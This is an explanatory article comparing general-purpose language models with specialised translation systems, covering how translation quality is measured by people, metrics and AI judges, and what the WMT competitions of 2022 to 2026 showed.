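# General-purpose language models and specialised translation systems: how they compare and what evidence can show it

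## What the systems are and what it means to match

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text or speech from one human language into another. For most of the past decade, people used dedicated services for this, such as Google Translate or DeepL. Since the end of 2022, they have also been able to use chatbots, which run on language models, programs that predict text of all kinds. Many users find that chatbots translate as well as the dedicated services, or better. This claim leaves unclear which systems are being compared and in what respect one is as good as the other.

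### Three ways to build a translator

The older method starts from parallel text, that is, texts paired with their translations: parliamentary records, film subtitles, manuals, web pages in two languages. Developers cut the texts into matching sentences and train a neural network on the pairs, usually an encoder-decoder network. The encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. The decoder then builds the translation piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, given the encoder's numbers and the pieces already in place, and in the simplest case it adds the likeliest one. During training the right answer is at hand, because a human translator wrote it. For a source sentence x and its human translation y₁ … yₙ, the developers adjust the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

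−[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x) ]

The quantity shrinks as the human translator's words become more probable. After training on millions of pairs, the network also gives sensible translations of sentences that were not in the training data. The result is a classic translation model. One example is Meta's NLLB-200, which covers about 200 languages and was presented by the NLLB Team in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). Its only inputs are a sentence and two language codes, so a user cannot ask for a politer tone, for example.

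Developers of a general-purpose language model minimise a sum of the same form, but the model has no separate source sentence. Each piece depends only on the text before it, which can be anything. Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of the current Gemini 4 Argon, was trained on web documents, code, images, audio and video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, attributes such models' ability to translate to incidental exposure to multilingual and parallel text. The web has many bilingual pages, phrasebooks and forum answers on how to say something in Portuguese. The most likely continuation of an English sentence followed by the words "in Portuguese" is a Portuguese version of that sentence.

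A second stage of training, on instructions and on human preferences between answers, makes the model respond to plain requests. The request is part of the text the model continues, so the user can add information to it, such as the reader's age, a list of terms or the previous chapter.

The third kind of system, a translation-tuned language model, is a cross between the other two. Developers take a finished general-purpose model and train it further on translation. The Google Translate Research Team describes an example in its *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). The team started from Gemma 3, a general model that anyone can download, and trained it further on parallel text, much of which came from another general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded translations that got higher automatic quality scores. About 30% of the training mix in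 the first step had nothing to do with translation; the team included it so that the model would still follow other instructions. Stap found that tuning on parallel text alone raised general translation quality but weakened control over formality and the handling of idioms.

Contrasting "translation systems" with "language models" makes much less sense now than it did in 2022. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) write in *North Small Translate*, a paper on Cohere's translation model, that the field has "almost fully transitioned" to large language models, and their own specialised system is a large language model. Google sells both designs through a single translation interface, where customers can choose between an older-style neural model and a Gemini-based one with extra training on translation (Google Cloud, *Compare models*). A comparison of Gemini with Google's translation service may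 therefore be a comparison of Gemini with a version of Gemini tuned for translation. When Tencent's Hunyuan Team tested its own tuned models in *Hy-MT3* (2026), it sorted the competing systems into three groups, none of them specifically for encoder-decoder networks: general models, translation-specialised models together with commercial services, and models in thinking mode, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

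So the open question is usually whether a tuned model's extra training on translation still gives it anything that a larger general model lacks. Classic models are still used where speed matters or where a tuned model lacks the language. At the 2025 competition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, the organisers ran NLLB against Tower+, a tuned family that was not built for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports 34.3 for NLLB from English into Bhojpuri and about 27 for both sizes of Tower+, on a score that counts characters shared with a human translation. The general model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than all three, with 40.6.

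### Five things "match" can mean

People who claim that a chatbot matches a specialised system often have a test in mind, and that test often gives each system a single score, averaged over many segments (the sentences or short paragraphs that judges score). Two systems with equal averages can still be very unequal. In an invented example, a company that makes infusion pumps needs its manual in German, French, Polish and Icelandic. It uses system A and is considering a move to system B. Reviewers score 1,000 segments in each language from 0 to 100.

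| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 87 | 87 |
| German, French, Polish, Icelandic | 88, 88, 86, 86 | 95, 94, 91, 68 |
| Segments with a dangerous error, out of 4,000 | 3 | 31 |
| Company's prescribed terms in place | 98% | 61% |
| Time per segment | 0.2 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Cost of the whole manual | $4 | $60 |

B matches A on average quality, but the company cannot use it. Its manual for Icelandic nurses would be bad. Its dangerous errors include turning "do not open the clamp while the pump is running" into an instruction to open it, in fluent Polish. Such errors barely affect the average because 31 of these segments, at a loss of 70 points each, lower a mean over 4,000 segments by about half a point. B also uses three different words for the same valve. Each is correct, so a reviewer who scores one segment at a time has no reason to take points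 off. B's delay and cost would also matter to a company that rewrites its manuals every week.

Real systems can also match under one of the five meanings and not another. Most of the figures below come from companies testing their own products, so they are better evidence that the five meanings differ than of which system is ahead.

Systems with similar overall scores can differ in quality by language, and this is the easiest kind of difference to document. In Cohere's tests, which used an AI model as the judge, the general models Gemma 4 31B and Inkling Small scored 79.5 and 78.5 overall. Gemma trailed by 73.5 to 77.8 in European languages and led by 88.4 to 79.6 in those of the Middle East and Asia. Someone translating into Czech could therefore reasonably choose a different model from someone translating into Korean. A similar pattern appeared when professional translators marked the errors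 made by TranslateGemma and the untuned Gemma 3 in ten language pairs. Each system's score was a weighted count of errors, so lower is better. The largest tuned model averaged about 5.9 over the ten pairs, and the untuned model of the same size about 6.4. From Japanese into English, however, the tuned model did worse, 13.4 against 11.6, which the team attributed to mistranslated names.

An average score is a poor guide to serious errors, which are rare. Tencent's largest Hy-MT3 model averaged 91.3 out of 100 on 5,000 samples of real-world text, and 40.6% of its translations got full marks, but 2.2%, or about 110, scored below 60. Such translations are a nuisance to someone who wants the gist of a news story, but how often they occur may be the only result that matters to a hospital or a court.

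Control means getting the translation one asked for, for example with the prescribed term, the formal "you", or web page code that still works afterwards. WMT's organisers treat it separately, and WMT (2026) listed glossaries, formality and valid output in formats such as HTML among the things it was considering for that year's competition. In the Cohere figures, DeepL's newer model and the general model Mistral Large 3 scored almost the same on quality, at 81.4 and 81.6. When the testers supplied a glossary, Mistral's translations contained the required term 91.2% of the time and DeepL's 47.8%. Some of that gap could come from the set-up, since the testers describe sending the glossary with an instruction to apply it, which is the form of input that general models get in training. On another test, a single document of about 9,900 words, DeepL was far ahead, with 56.5 against 20.0. A customer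 with a glossary would therefore choose differently from one with a very long document, even though the two systems have almost the same average quality.

Systems can also match on quality at a given price and speed. Google Cloud's *Translate text* puts its older-style neural model at about 100 milliseconds per translation, up to 20 times faster than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model that is now some generations old. Google rates its tuned model as slower than the older-style model but better. These are a seller's figures, but nobody seriously disputes that small single-purpose models are quick and models that reason before answering are slow. The Hunyuan Team estimates that thinking mode typically takes from several times to more than ten times the computing work. Whether equal quality at ten times the cost counts as a match depends on how much one is translating, such as a single letter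 or two million product descriptions.

### Why the product name does not identify the system

Someone who says "I tried it in ChatGPT" has named a product but not a model version, which is a fixed set of trained parameters. The company behind the product decides which version each user gets and for how long.

The model a person uses in ChatGPT can depend on their account. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to paying customers, but not to people on the free plan or without an account. Two people who compared ChatGPT's Turkish that month may therefore have been comparing two models. OpenAI also has a separate web page, ChatGPT Translate, which it opened on January 15, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026). Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* reports that the company had not confirmed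 which model powered it.

Researchers mostly send their texts through the programming interface rather than the app, because the interface lets a developer ask for a model by name. The app usually adds hidden instructions that the interface leaves out, so the two can give different translations even when they use the same model. The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, stands for whatever model ChatGPT is using at the time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records its release on May 28, 2026 and updates on June 24, August 6 and October 7, so results from a June test under that name apply to a system that had been replaced by autumn. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a snapshot, which OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes as a way to lock in a specific version so that its behaviour stays consistent.

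Specialised services are no more transparent. According to DeepL's *FAQ Classic model sunset*, a program that called DeepL in early 2026 without stating a preference got a model more than two years old, while one that asked for the best quality got the current model. Customers can choose speed or quality but not a version, as DeepL's *Understanding model types* explains. DeepL does at least report which kind of model produced the translation.

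Even an exact version name can leave some doubt about which model produced a translation. According to the *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Anthropic's safeguards send many flagged questions about biology and computer security to less capable models. A tester who submits virology abstracts might therefore get some translations from a model other than the one named.

Thinking mode matters more than any of this, judging by the Hy-MT3 results. The team ran the same general models with thinking off and on and averaged their scores over four sets of test texts. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 86.0 to 92.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 84.3 to 94.1. The tuned Hy-MT3, which does not think before it answers, scored 88.5, so it beat both general models with thinking off and lost to both with thinking on. The size of these gains should be treated with caution, because one of the two AI judges behind the scores was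 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash itself. A different judge, from OpenAI, gave much smaller gains, from 81.5 to 82.8 for Kimi and from 79.0 to 82.7 for DeepSeek. That judge gave Hy-MT3 81.9, so it still ranked above both models with thinking off and below both with thinking on.

Models often have more reasoning settings than on and off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and no way to turn reasoning off. At WMT in 2025 the organisers ran Qwen3-235B with reasoning disabled and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no limit on it, so Gemini's ranking applies to that setting. As a result of the setting, Gemini produced 6.6 times as much output and became the most expensive model to test.

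The last factor is the prompt, the wording of the request. The WMT organisers gave every language model the same general instruction, and they warn that this may disadvantage tuned models such as Tower+, which were trained on particular wordings. Cohere's developers found that their model overfitted when they trained it with one fixed wording, so they switched to thousands of paraphrases. Google's team trained TranslateGemma on a single prompt, which casts the model as a professional translator between two named languages and asks for the translation with no commentary. They recommend that users keep to this prompt, so a tester who types "translate this" instead is not using the model as its developers advise.

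## How translation quality is measured

A claim that a chatbot translates as well as DeepL usually rests on scores from people or software. Researchers treat careful human scores as the standard. They use software because it is quick and cheap, and they judge it by how well its scores agree with human ones. Human scorers often disagree, which limits how precise either kind of score can be.

### How people score translations

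In direct assessment, the simplest protocol, a rater reads the source text and one translation and scores the translation from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers often convert each score into its distance from that rater's average before comparing systems. Readers cannot tell from the score what was wrong with the translation.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), expert raters mark each faulty stretch of text, name the type of error, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and judge its severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual deductions as 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a segment with no errors scores 0.

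Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper combination of the two. Raters mark errors as minor or major without naming their type, then use a slider to score the translation from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"), with 33 for "flawed" and 66 for "good". Marking the errors makes them read closely, but they choose the score themselves.

In an invented example, a German station notice reads "Der Zug nach Ulm fällt heute aus. Bitte nehmen Sie den Bus vor dem Haupteingang." This means "The train to Ulm is cancelled today. Please take the bus in front of the main entrance." A system translates it as "The train to Ulm is delayed today. Please take the bus before the main entrance."

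| Marked text | Correct version | MQM type | Severity | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delayed | cancelled | mistranslation | major | −5 |
| before | in front of | word choice | minor | −1 |
| Total | | | | −6 |

An ESA rater would mark the same two words and then pick a score. One rater might give 40 because passengers will wait for a train that is not coming, while another might give 60 because most of them will still find the bus. MQM leaves less room for such differences but still requires judgement. A rater who thinks that "before the main entrance" could send people to the wrong stop would call that error major too, and the total would fall to −10. The fixed weights also produce odd ties, since a translation with six misplaced commas would score −6 as well.

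Contrastive ESA (cESA) shows the rater several translations of the same text side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) also replaced the slider with five-point steps and tied score ranges to the work a translation still needs. A score of 85 or more means the translation needs little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision, and 20 or less means someone has to translate the text again. Professional translators tried the protocol on 97 English segments that nine systems and one human had translated into Japanese. With three translations on the screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. But raters were no more consistent with themselves, and they marked fewer errors per segment (1.5 against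 1.9), so they may have saved some of the time by marking less thoroughly.

The number of translations on the screen also changed the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.4 when raters saw one translation at a time and 83.2 when they saw three, and the human translation rose from fifth place to third. A translation scored only about half a point lower on average when it was shown beside a better one. ESA and cESA scores are therefore not on the same scale. This affects comparisons between years, because WMT (2026) adopted cESA for that year's competition after using mostly ESA the year before.

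### Counting shared words and characters

The oldest automatic scores still in wide use compare the output with a reference translation, which is a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. This penalty counters the gain in precision that a system could get by leaving out difficult parts.

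The score chrF works on characters, which is kinder to languages where words have many endings. It takes all runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. P is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output, each averaged over the six lengths. In the standard setting R counts for more than P:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

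Suppose the reference for the first sentence of the station notice is "The train to Ulm is cancelled today". The table compares the system's wrong translation with a correct paraphrase.

| | "The train to Ulm is delayed today" | "There is no service to Ulm today" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Word pairs shared | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Triples shared | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Runs of four shared | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
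| BLEU (×100) | 64 | 0 |
| Character P and R | 0.71 and 0.66 | 0.31 and 0.28 |
| chrF (×100) | 67 | 29 |

The paraphrase gives passengers the information they need, yet both formulas score it far below the mistranslation. Standard software replaces the zeros with small fractions, which raises the paraphrase's BLEU to about 16 but still leaves it below the mistranslation. The effect is weaker over a whole test, because BLEU pools the counts from all segments and most good translations share some wording with the reference. Even so, a system gains points when its phrasing happens to match that of the reference translators, whether or not its translations are better.

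### Networks trained on human scores

Learned metrics are trained to predict the score a human rater would give. COMET-22 passes the source, the translation and the reference through a multilingual language model, which turns each into a list of numbers. Further layers combine the lists into one score. Its developers trained it on translations that people had scored by direct assessment, mostly at WMT between 2017 and 2019, and minimised the sum of squared differences between the predicted and human scores. CometKiwi, a related metric, doesn't use a reference, so it can score translations of text that has no reference translation.

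xCOMET has a second task, which is to mark the words that are wrong and how serious each error is. Google's MetricX-25, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, starts from the general model Gemma 3. Its training had two stages, the first on direct assessments and the second on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Each training example carried a label for the type of score, so that the network could predict either.

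A metric trained on quality ratings is limited by those ratings, which mostly cover older systems and a limited set of languages. It can also give equally good translations different scores in different languages. *XQ-MEval (2026)* tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that their scores varied by language. An average over twenty languages may therefore depend partly on which languages a system translates well, because the same improvement can raise the score more in one language than in another.

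### Asking a language model to judge

A tester can also ask a general-purpose model for a score. With GEMBA, the best-known prompt of this kind, the model receives the source and the translation and gives a rating. With a later version, it lists errors in the style of MQM. Some prompts include a human translation as a reference. This helps when the model understands the source poorly, but a mistake or unusual word choice in the reference can count against a good translation.

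In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) use GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to score translations without reference translations. They send it three separate requests. The first covers only errors of meaning and includes the source and the translation. The second covers grammar, spelling and style and includes only the translation. The third covers the consistency of names and terms and includes the whole translated document. The model rates each error from 1 (a slight change of wording) to 4 (a substantial distortion), and the score is the negative sum of these ratings, so errors rated 2, 1 and 3 give −6. The check on names and terms changed about 10% of segment scores but did not change the ranking of the systems, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in tracking terms over a long text.

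Other judges score a translation without marking its errors. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) ask GPT-5.4 only for a score, with reasoning switched off, because they wanted a judge cheap enough to use on large volumes of text. It was harder to decide which score should count as "free of errors". They had only ESA data for setting that threshold, and could not know whether raters using cESA would treat the same score as free of errors.

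Kim and colleagues also used their judge to rank the systems in the 2026 WMT competition before the human scores were out. For Czech into German and Czech into Vietnamese, the competition had two human entries, a translation made from scratch and a machine translation corrected by a person. In both languages, the judge ranked the corrected version first and the one made from scratch fifteenth. The correctors may have done better work, or the judge may have penalised the freer choices of someone who had not started from a machine's wording, in which case it would understate how good human translators are. Kim and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names two further biases to check for: a judge may favour a translation because of its position in the prompt, or favour its own output.

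### Testing a measure against people

Researchers test a measure by comparing it with human scores for the same translations, either for whole systems or for single segments.

At the system level, the plainest test is pairwise accuracy. In an invented case, people give three systems 88, 84 and 83, and a metric gives them 0.80, 0.74 and 0.76. The metric agrees with people on two of the three pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. It loses as much for swapping the two systems that people could barely tell apart as it would for swapping the best and the worst. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) corrects this. For each pair of systems A and B, a significance test on the human scores gives a value p that is near 0 if A is clearly better, near 1 if B is clearly better and around 0.5 if the result is open. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p. The credit for the pair is

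1 − | p(human) − p(metric) |

and SPA is the average credit over all pairs. If people clearly prefer A (p = 0.02) and the metric is undecided (p = 0.45), the metric gets 0.57 for that pair.

Correlation is the older approach. Pearson correlation is 1 when the metric's scores rise in an exact straight line with the human scores and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Its main weakness is that one very bad system can produce a high correlation even if the metric cannot rank the good ones (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026, *Mind Which Bird You Favour*).

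Segment-level comparisons can also mislead, because some texts are hard for every system and a metric that only detects hard texts will appear to agree with people. To avoid this, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For two systems that have translated the same segment, PDP takes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores, which cancels out the segment's difficulty. It then correlates these differences over the whole test.

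WMT runs a yearly competition for measures as well as for translation systems. In 2025 it covered 16 language pairs and 48 measures, with about 20 translation systems for each pair, and the organisers chose source texts that are hard to translate. To evaluate measures on single segments, they counted how often a measure and a human rater agreed on which of two translations was better, or agreed that the two were equally good. In 2026 the organisers used 21 language pairs, cESA scores as the human standard, and PDP for single segments.

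The organisers' findings for 2026 appear in the conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3* reprints some of the results, for the eight language pairs that the organisers asked entrants to prioritise. The table shows these alongside Lavie and colleagues' 2025 figures, which cover the 14 pairs with references.

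| Measure | Uses a reference | 2025 systems (SPA) | 2025 segments (accuracy) | 2026 systems (SPA) | 2026 segments (PDP) | 2026 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | no | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | no | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – | – |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
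| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | – | – | 0.822 | 0.540 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 | 0.575 |

In 2025 AI judges were the best at ranking systems but poor at ranking single translations. On segments, GPT-4.1 scored slightly below the 0.494 of a control metric that uses only the translation. A metric that counts shared characters beat both. The organisers were surprised and had no firm explanation, but suggested that harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages might all have contributed. Replacing SPA with plain pairwise accuracy barely changed the results.

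By 2026 the judges led at both levels, with a wide margin on segments. Newer models are the obvious explanation, but the two sets of columns cannot show how much the judges themselves improved, because the segment measure, the human protocol and the languages changed in the same year. Tencent also chose the rows, and the subtitle of the findings suggests that its selection may leave out some strong smaller models.

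chrF's good showing at the system level is less strange than it looks. Its errors on single sentences, like the one in the station notice, partly cancel over hundreds of segments. It is also hard for developers to exploit by accident. Several teams choose among candidate translations with a learned metric, and Kocmi and colleagues warned in their preliminary ranking for 2025 that this can inflate a system's automatic scores. When Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis on a selection of systems to check for such tuning, COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely moved, from 0.789 to 0.786.

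References help judges too. In 2025, TASER, a judge based on OpenAI's o3, agreed with raters on 54.9% of segment comparisons when it had a reference and on 49.9% when it did not. The references changed in 2026, and according to WMT they consist of machine output that people have corrected or software has selected. Such references keep some of the original system's wording, so systems that use similar wording have an advantage under chrF.

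All of these figures cover systems of very mixed quality, and strong systems are easier to tell from weak ones than from each other. *In the Blind* (2026) reports a comparison that Kanojia, Lo and colleagues made while preparing references for the 2026 competition. Across seven families of mostly strong systems, the rank correlation between MetricX and human ESA scores was 0.07, which is close to zero. Seven families is a small sample, but comparing a leading chatbot with a leading specialised system also means comparing strong systems.

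### How far raters disagree

To measure how much human raters disagree, Tencent's team had ten professional annotators each score 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each of 217 source texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two of these raters would differ by about 18 points on a typical translation, which is close to the 17 to 20 points that Zouhar and colleagues found for English into Japanese.

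A single rater's score for a single segment is therefore unreliable, since a 75 could easily have been a 60 or a 90. Averages are much steadier. With one rater per segment and 100 segments, disagreement of this size leaves a standard error of about 1.6 points on a system's average and about 2.2 on the difference between two systems, so a one-point lead is no evidence that one system is better. Adding segments reduces this error, but it does not remove the bias that arises if a strict rater scores mostly one system's output, so it matters that the same people score all the systems.

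Raters agree more when they only have to choose the better of two translations. Gao and colleagues had three people compare pairs of translations into Chinese and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for complete agreement. For overall quality, kappa was 0.66 for translations from English and 0.75 for those from Russian. Agreement was lowest on consistency of style, at 0.57 and 0.62 respectively.

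TransRubric, the AI judge in the Tencent study, had a standard deviation of only 3.31 points when it scored each translation ten times. Tencent presents this as a strength, but it is comparing the variation among ten different people with the variation in one judge's repeated scores. A judge could also be consistent because it misreads the same idiom every time. The team's other test is more informative, because it measured how often each rater's preference between two translations matched a gold standard, which English translation experts made by revising the annotators' scores. TransRubric matched it for 59.9% of the pairs, against 54.7% for the average annotator and 61.3% for the best. The judge did well, since the annotators had the advantage of a standard based on their own scores. But even the best rater disagreed with the standard on more than a third of the pairs.

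TransRubric also scored 0.832 on the WMT 2026 data, slightly above the 0.830 of a plain Gemini 3.6 Flash prompt. However, TransRubric used Gemini 3.6 Flash as its judge in that test, while Tencent's translation scores came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.5, so the WMT result does not show how well those two judges agree with people.

Even when human raters and automatic metrics agree, both may miss problems that matter to a reader. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation (2026)* compared scores for translated documents that differed in how well their segments fitted together. Human ESA scores varied by no more than three points, as did scores from 14 automatic metrics. The metrics designed for whole documents tended to give slightly higher scores to documents whose segments fitted together less well.

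## Blind human evaluations at the annual WMT competition, 2022 to 2026

The WMT organisers choose the texts, the competing systems and the scoring method for everyone, whereas a company that tests its own translation system makes these choices itself. In early summer the organisers publish untranslated texts and give teams about two weeks to return translations. Professional raters then score the translations without knowing which system produced them. No other evidence on chatbots and specialised systems is as independent of the companies that sell them. The scores apply only to the model versions that existed at the deadline, and to texts that are harder than those most people need translated.

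### How the competition works

The organisers need new texts every year because a model's training data may include old tests and their published translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 test. Its English part included opinion pieces from that February, discussions from the social network Mastodon, two chapters of an amateur story published in April, and short YouTube clips with automatic transcripts. The organisers used only texts that were originally in the source language, because using a translation as the source can distort the scores.

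The organisers also looked for difficult texts. For news, social media and video clips, they used a program that predicted from the source text alone how well machines would translate it, and kept the texts with the lowest predicted quality. They discarded 90% of the video clips this way, then about two thirds of the rest after checking them by hand. Hard texts make it easier to tell strong systems apart, and the same systems would probably score closer together on a routine email.

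Teams can enter almost any system in the unconstrained track, including one that sends every text to another company's chatbot. The constrained track is for smaller models that other researchers can download. For 2026, WMT limited constrained systems to 20 billion parameters in total and required teams to release the trained model. Constrained systems compete only with each other, while unconstrained systems compete with every system.

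Of the 60 systems in 2025, 36 came from participants. The organisers collected translations from the other 24, which were language models and online translation services. The online services appear under code names such as ONLINE-B and ONLINE-W, so readers can see that a commercial engine did badly but not whether it was DeepL, Google or someone else. The code names also hide each engine's design, which matters more now that Google sells a Gemini-based model through its translation service.

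WMT reports its results in clusters. The organisers list the systems by average score and draw a line wherever every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. Suppose four systems average 86, 85, 83 and 74, and the only significant differences are between the last system and each of the others. The first three form the top cluster and all count as winners.

A system may share the top cluster because it is as good as the leader, or because the raters scored too few segments to show that it is worse. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that seven of eight systems fell into one cluster in WMT's own ESA scores for a sample of texts. When the researchers had people score the same systems again, the scores formed six clusters with ESA and seven with a revised protocol. Most of the seven-way tie therefore came from the way the first scores were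 collected.

### 2022 to 2024: general-purpose models arrive

The 2022 competition is a useful baseline because it was the last one without chatbots, and all the entrants were systems built for translation. ChatGPT came out about a week before the conference. The task covered 11 language pairs in 21 directions (English into Czech and Czech into English count as two). Raters used two versions of direct assessment. Commercial engines such as ONLINE-W finished near the top in several directions.

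The 2023 competition covered 14 translation directions and again used a form of direct assessment. The organisers added GPT-4, giving it five example translations in its prompt but no training for the task. It was among the best systems in several directions but did not lead in all of them. The organisers subtitled their report "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet", where LLM means large language model.

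The 2024 findings paper was subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". Raters used error span annotation (ESA) for the first time that year, and the organisers collected translations from eight language models and four online engines. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, reached the top cluster in nine of the 11 translation directions. Tower 70B, a translation-tuned model from Unbabel, had led the preliminary ranking, which used automatic scores.

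The specialised entrants also changed, and by 2025 most participants were using large language models, which they had usually trained further. From then on, WMT mainly compared large general models with smaller tuned ones, and classic translation models played a minor part.

### 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead in most languages

In 2025, human raters scored 16 translation directions, and software alone scored another 15. The raters used ESA, except from English into Korean and from Japanese into Chinese, where they used MQM. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and, according to Kocmi and colleagues, beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Its lead may be partly due to the organisers not limiting its reasoning. The best constrained system was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a tuned model from Tencent, which reached the top cluster of the constrained category in ten pairs.

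To test contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rescore ten of the 2025 entries for English into Japanese. The table gives the average scores when raters saw one translation at a time and when they saw three.

| Entry | Kind | One at a time | Three at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general-purpose model | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Algharb | translation-tuned model | 80.1 | 82.6 |
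| Human translation | – | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| Claude 4 | general-purpose model | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| Command A-MT | translation-tuned model | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general-purpose model | 72.5 | 77.1 |
| Mistral Medium | general-purpose model | 70.9 | 76.1 |
| ONLINE-B | commercial engine | 72.4 | 76.0 |
| Yolu | participant's system | 66.4 | 70.8 |
| Laniqo | participant's system | 58.0 | 64.5 |

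General-purpose and translation-tuned models alternate in the ranking. Algharb was within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cohere's Command A-MT was level with Claude 4. With only 97 segments, gaps of a point or two don't show which system is better. ONLINE-B scored seven to eight points below Gemini, which is a large enough gap to take seriously, but it comes from one engine in one translation direction.

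Human translations were in the top cluster in only six of 15 language pairs. In each of the other nine, at least one system scored significantly higher than the human translator, whereas human translations used to be treated as the upper limit on quality. This does not show that the systems beat good translators in general, because a competition usually has one commissioned translation per direction, and its quality depends on who was hired and how much time they had. Spoken material was the hardest to translate, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts, and literary text was the easiest.

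### How the 2025 automatic ranking went wrong

The organisers published a preliminary ranking based on automatic scores in August 2025 and the human results in November. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but human raters scored it considerably lower than the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have been first in at most one pair in the automatic ranking, yet it won 14 pairs in the human evaluation.

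One possible cause is that the preliminary ranking favoured systems that use an automatic metric to choose among candidate translations, a bias Kocmi and colleagues had warned of. Whether such a system produces better translations depends on how well the metric can tell good versions apart.

On the 2025 texts, the largest CometKiwi model could hardly pick out the translation that people rated highest. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took the human scores for English into Chinese and English into Russian and drew eight translations of each text at random. Random guessing would find the highest-rated translation 12.5% of the time, and the model found it 14.1% of the time for Chinese. Its rank correlation with the human ordering was close to zero, at 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, and the other five metrics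 they tried did worse.

AI judges that compared the translations two at a time did better. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreement with the human ordering was 0.21 to 0.23 for Chinese and about 0.3 for Russian, and they picked the top-rated translation in roughly a fifth of the Chinese cases and a third of the Russian ones. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the human scores, because raters disagree so much on single segments. Even so, a system that used an older metric to choose its translations in 2025 would have gained a good deal in the preliminary ranking but little in the human evaluation.

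For 2026 the organisers stopped publishing a preliminary ranking, and they also stopped using automatic scores to decide which systems people should evaluate.

### 2026: more languages, instructions and side-by-side scoring

Over the five years, the competition's design changed most in 2026. Of that year's 23 translation directions, 11 were new: Czech into Vietnamese, Chinese into Japanese, and English into Eastern Armenian, Belarusian, Traditional Chinese, Indonesian, Kazakh, Ladin, Ligurian, Northern Sámi and Thai. Ladin and Ligurian are small languages of northern Italy, and speakers of Northern Sámi live in the far north of Scandinavia and Finland.

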